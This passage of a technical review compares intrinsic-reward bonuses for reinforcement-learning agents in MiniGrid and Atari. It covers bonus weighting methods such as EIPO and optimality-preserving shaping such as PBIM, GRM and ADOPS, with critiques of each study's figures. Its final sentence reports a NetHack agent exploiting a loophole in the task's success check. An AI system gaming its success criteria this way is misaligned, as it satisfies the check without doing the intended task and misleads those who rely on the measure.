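The DIAYN agents practised skills for 25 million frames before they trained on the task. On most maps with the compact code, they covered more of the grid than any other agent but earned less than agents with no intrinsic reward, so coverage alone is a poor measure of useful exploration. They had learned to visit places that were easy to tell apart, such as corners, which did not help them find the goal.

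In *Minding Motivation* (2025), Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues followed the same protocol but studied how bonuses alter the final policy. They trained each kind of agent ten times on each of five maps, four that an agent can learn without a bonus and one that is harder. The paper gives conflicting figures for training length, but its settings imply about 2 million steps per run, a twentieth of what Kayal and colleagues used.

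The agents did as follows with and without a bonus:

- *DoorKey, 8 by 8.* The agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door. Without a bonus it failed in two of ten runs. The state count brought success soonest, followed by ICM. Maximum entropy also failed in two runs.
- *DoorKey, 16 by 16.* Only agents with the state count ever learned the task, in four of ten runs.
- *RedBlueDoors.* The agent must open a red door and then a blue one. Without a bonus it failed in two runs, while agents with the state count or ICM always succeeded. Maximum entropy led to a poor policy.
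- *Empty room.* The state count and maximum entropy sped up learning slightly. They also increased coverage, but mostly after the agent already knew the way to the goal.
- *FourRooms.* The goal and the starting point move each episode. Every bonus lowered the average return, though the state count did so only slightly, and none clearly increased coverage.

To compare behaviour, the researchers ran the trained agents for 5,000 steps on each of ten layouts and recorded the share of time they spent on every square. *Policy divergence* is the sum of the absolute differences between these shares and those of agents trained without a bonus. For example, if one agent spends half its time in each of two squares and another splits its time 70/30 between them, the divergence is 0.2 + 0.2, or 0.4. The measure ranges from 0, for identical shares, to 2, for agents that never use the same squares.

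| Map | State count | Maximum entropy | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 by 8 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Empty room | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| FourRooms | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| RedBlueDoors | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

Some of these changes made the agents play worse. In DoorKey, agents with the state count still took detours at the end of training. In FourRooms, agents with maximum entropy or ICM searched too long inside each room. But in RedBlueDoors, agents with ICM walked almost straight from one door to the other, which was closer to ideal play than anything the agents without a bonus did.

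Villalobos-Arias and colleagues think the bonuses distracted agents in FourRooms from the goal. The bonus sizes do not fit this explanation well. The state count bonus had a weight of 1 and did little harm, while the maximum entropy bonus had a weight of 0.00001, which adds at most 0.00002 per step. A bonus this small can hardly make wandering worth more than the goal, though it could still steer an agent that has not yet found any other reward.

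In RedBlueDoors, the weight of maximum entropy was smaller by another factor of ten, yet the divergence was the highest in the table. Some of that divergence probably reflects ordinary variation between runs. Separating this variation from the effect of the bonus would require measuring how far agents trained without a bonus diverge from each other.

Short training may also have made the FourRooms results look worse. Agents earned about 0.6 there, compared with 0.9 in the earlier study by Kayal and colleagues. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues suggest that the earlier study used a single layout in each run, but Kayal and colleagues say the map changes between episodes, so their longer training is the more likely reason for the difference.

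### Adjusting the weight during training

The simplest remedy for distraction is to give the bonus less weight when it stops being useful. Chen and colleagues tried several fixed weights for RND in a sample of Atari games and found none that worked well in all of them. Their method, *extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization* (EIPO), adjusts the balance automatically. It looks for the policy with the highest combined return among those that achieve the best possible score.

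Nobody knows the best possible score in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the score alone and uses it as the standard. The main policy learns from

r = (1 + α)e + i

where the bonus i already includes its usual weight. If the main policy scores less than the score-only policy, the program raises α, which makes points count for more. If it scores more, the program lowers α. In the wandering example, the break-even bonus becomes 0.01 × (1 + α), so a bonus of 0.02 stops being a distraction once α exceeds 1.

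The two policies take turns playing, and each learns from the other's games as well as its own. This avoids the need for a second set of games, but it works only while the policies remain similar.

With EIPO, the probability of outscoring an agent without a bonus rose from 0.49 to 0.65. EIPO also beat RND in games where Chen and colleagues had tuned RND's weight separately, which suggests that the best weight changes during training. In most games α rose over time, but in Carnival it fell late in training and the score then jumped. A schedule that reduced the bonus over time did worse than EIPO overall.

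In games where RND already helped, EIPO's average was slightly higher than RND's, but the difference was well within the margin of error. EIPO also needs a second policy and two extra settings, the starting value of α and the rate at which α changes. The same settings worked less consistently with ICM, so other bonuses may need different settings.

At any moment, EIPO uses one balance for the whole game. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* describes a small network that instead sets a separate weight for each state. The network learns to make the weighted bonus correlate with the score that follows. If surprises near the key tend to precede success, unlike those in an empty corner, the bonus near the key should grow. A penalty keeps the weights from moving too far from 1.

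The researchers added this network to PPO with ICM and ran it five times on each of five MiniGrid tasks. In four of the tasks, the agent learned faster and more steadily than with fixed weights. In the fifth, a large empty room, the method did not clearly help. The agent almost never reached the goal early in training, so its later score was nearly always zero and could not correlate with the bonus. The method is therefore least able to help before the first reward, when an agent most needs guidance. It adds little computation, with one extra update per round of training.

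The comparison with fixed weights may have been uneven. The method rescales prediction errors within each batch and rewards those above average, so the bonus does not fade by itself even when all the errors are small. Both the fixed and adaptive weights ranged from 0.1 to 2, but the program multiplied the adaptive weights by a further 0.001. If it did not do the same to the fixed weights, the adaptive bonus was at least 50 times smaller for the same surprise, and its smaller size alone could explain the steadier learning.

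A designer can also search for a schedule that changes the weights during training. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba, 2026) combines the task reward with a count bonus, a reward for being close to the goal, and a reward for any action that changes the agent's position, direction or what it is carrying. Five numbers describe the schedule for each reward's weight. An evolutionary algorithm proposes schedules, trains an agent from scratch on each, and keeps and varies those that lead to the highest task reward.

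On a small DoorKey map, the best of four such algorithms found a schedule with an average return of 0.744 over ten runs, compared with 0.668 for the task reward alone. The standard deviations were 0.083 and 0.135, so the gain is uncertain. In KeyCorridor, where the agent has to fetch a ball from a locked room, one algorithm's schedule did slightly better than the task reward alone (0.902 against 0.871). Two others found schedules that earned no reward in seven of ten runs. The search scored each schedule on a single training run, so it could easily pick one that had done well by chance.

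The return was zero on both maps when the three extra rewards had equal weight throughout. An agent can turn back and forth beside the goal and earn two of them without finishing. All the evolved schedules began with novelty as the largest of the three.

With 12 candidates and 15 generations, the search takes up to 180 complete training runs to find a schedule for one task. A designer with that much computing power could instead train an ordinary agent for far longer.

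### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

None of these weighting methods guarantees that the best policy with the bonus added is also the best one for the score. Potential-based shaping does, but its original form requires a potential that depends only on the state of the game, while a novelty bonus also depends on everything the agent has seen before. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) extended the guarantee to such bonuses.

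The basic method, PBIM, lets the agent collect bonuses during the episode and deducts them all at the last step. Later rewards are discounted more, so the deduction must be larger than the bonuses to cancel them exactly. In the wandering example, the ten bonuses on the way to the goal are worth 0.19 when discounted to the start. The program deducts 0.21 on arrival, which is also worth 0.19 after discounting, so the walk is worth 0.90, as it would be without a bonus. Wandering until a time limit now earns nothing.

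The deduction grows quickly with episode length. After 1,000 steps of wandering, it would be about 46,000 points, in a game where reaching the goal earns 1 point. A second version of PBIM subtracts the average bonus at every step, which keeps the final deduction smaller.

*Generalized reward matching* (GRM) spreads the deductions out. In the version that Forbes and colleagues tested, the program takes back each bonus after a fixed delay, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. With a delay of ten steps, a bonus of 0.02 leads to a later deduction of 0.022. A delay of zero cancels the bonus immediately, and a delay longer than the episode makes GRM the same as PBIM.

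Both methods need almost no extra computation. In tests on DoorKey and a cliff-walking task, they kept agents from settling on a policy that neglected the real reward, and agents using some versions learned faster than agents with the ordinary bonus. The guarantee holds only if episodes end and each bonus does not depend on the agent's later actions, which excludes most empowerment rewards.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that on Montezuma's Revenge, a harder test, PBIM and GRM did no better than plain RND, which has no such guarantee. PIES, an earlier method that reduces the weight of the bonus to zero before training ends, did no better either. The paper attributes the failure of PBIM and GRM to a restriction that prevents an agent's actions from affecting the total bonus it expects to keep.

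Their alternative, ADOPS, adjusts the bonus only when it would change which action is best. Suppose opening a door leads to 5 points and turning back leads to 4, and ignore later bonuses. With a bonus of 0.5 for turning back, opening the door is still better, so ADOPS keeps the bonus. A bonus of 3 would make turning back better, so ADOPS cuts it to just under 1. If a negative bonus would make the best action seem worse than another, ADOPS raises it.

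ADOPS therefore lets the agent earn more novelty by one route than by another throughout training. It does not require episodes to end, and it did better than plain RND in Montezuma's Revenge. It relies on the agent's own estimates of how many points each action leads to. These estimates are least accurate where points are rare, which is also where a bonus matters most. The proof covers an ideal version that uses the true values.

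### The best policy and the policy an agent learns

A guarantee about the best policy does not ensure that an agent will learn that policy in the time available. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, whose team included GRM's designers, raised this objection after testing GRM with three of the MiniGrid bonuses. On the large DoorKey map, GRM raised the number of successful runs with the state-count bonus from four to six, but in RedBlueDoors it lowered the number from ten to seven. On the small DoorKey map, agents with GRM took longer to reach the highest reward.

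If GRM removed the influence of a bonus, agents trained with it should also behave more like agents trained without a bonus. The divergence between their policies fell in only five of the 12 combinations of bonus and map, and rose in the other seven. In the empty room, GRM raised the divergence for the state-count bonus from 0.42 to 0.79.

These figures show that the guarantee has little effect in short training, but they do not contradict it. Agents trained without a bonus are a poor substitute for the best policy, since some of them never learned the task, and an agent can diverge from them by performing better. Several routes may also be equally good, so two perfect agents can have a high divergence. A better test would train the agents for much longer on a map whose best return is known, and measure how close their returns come to it.

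The results in Montezuma's Revenge support the objection more strongly. No agent comes near the best possible policy, so how quickly it finds a good one matters more. Plain RND did at least as well as PBIM and GRM. A designer who expects training to end long before the agent masters the game has little reason to prefer a method that guarantees the optimal policy is preserved, unless it also learns faster, as ADOPS did.

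The guarantee that a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged is more valuable when the agent can master the game. In the wandering example, more training makes an agent with the ordinary bonus more certain to avoid the goal, whereas an agent with PBIM should eventually learn to walk there. But the guarantee also preserves any loopholes in the score. In NetHack, hallucinating the Oracle satisfied the task's own success check, so a bonus with this guarantee would not have ruled out that trick.
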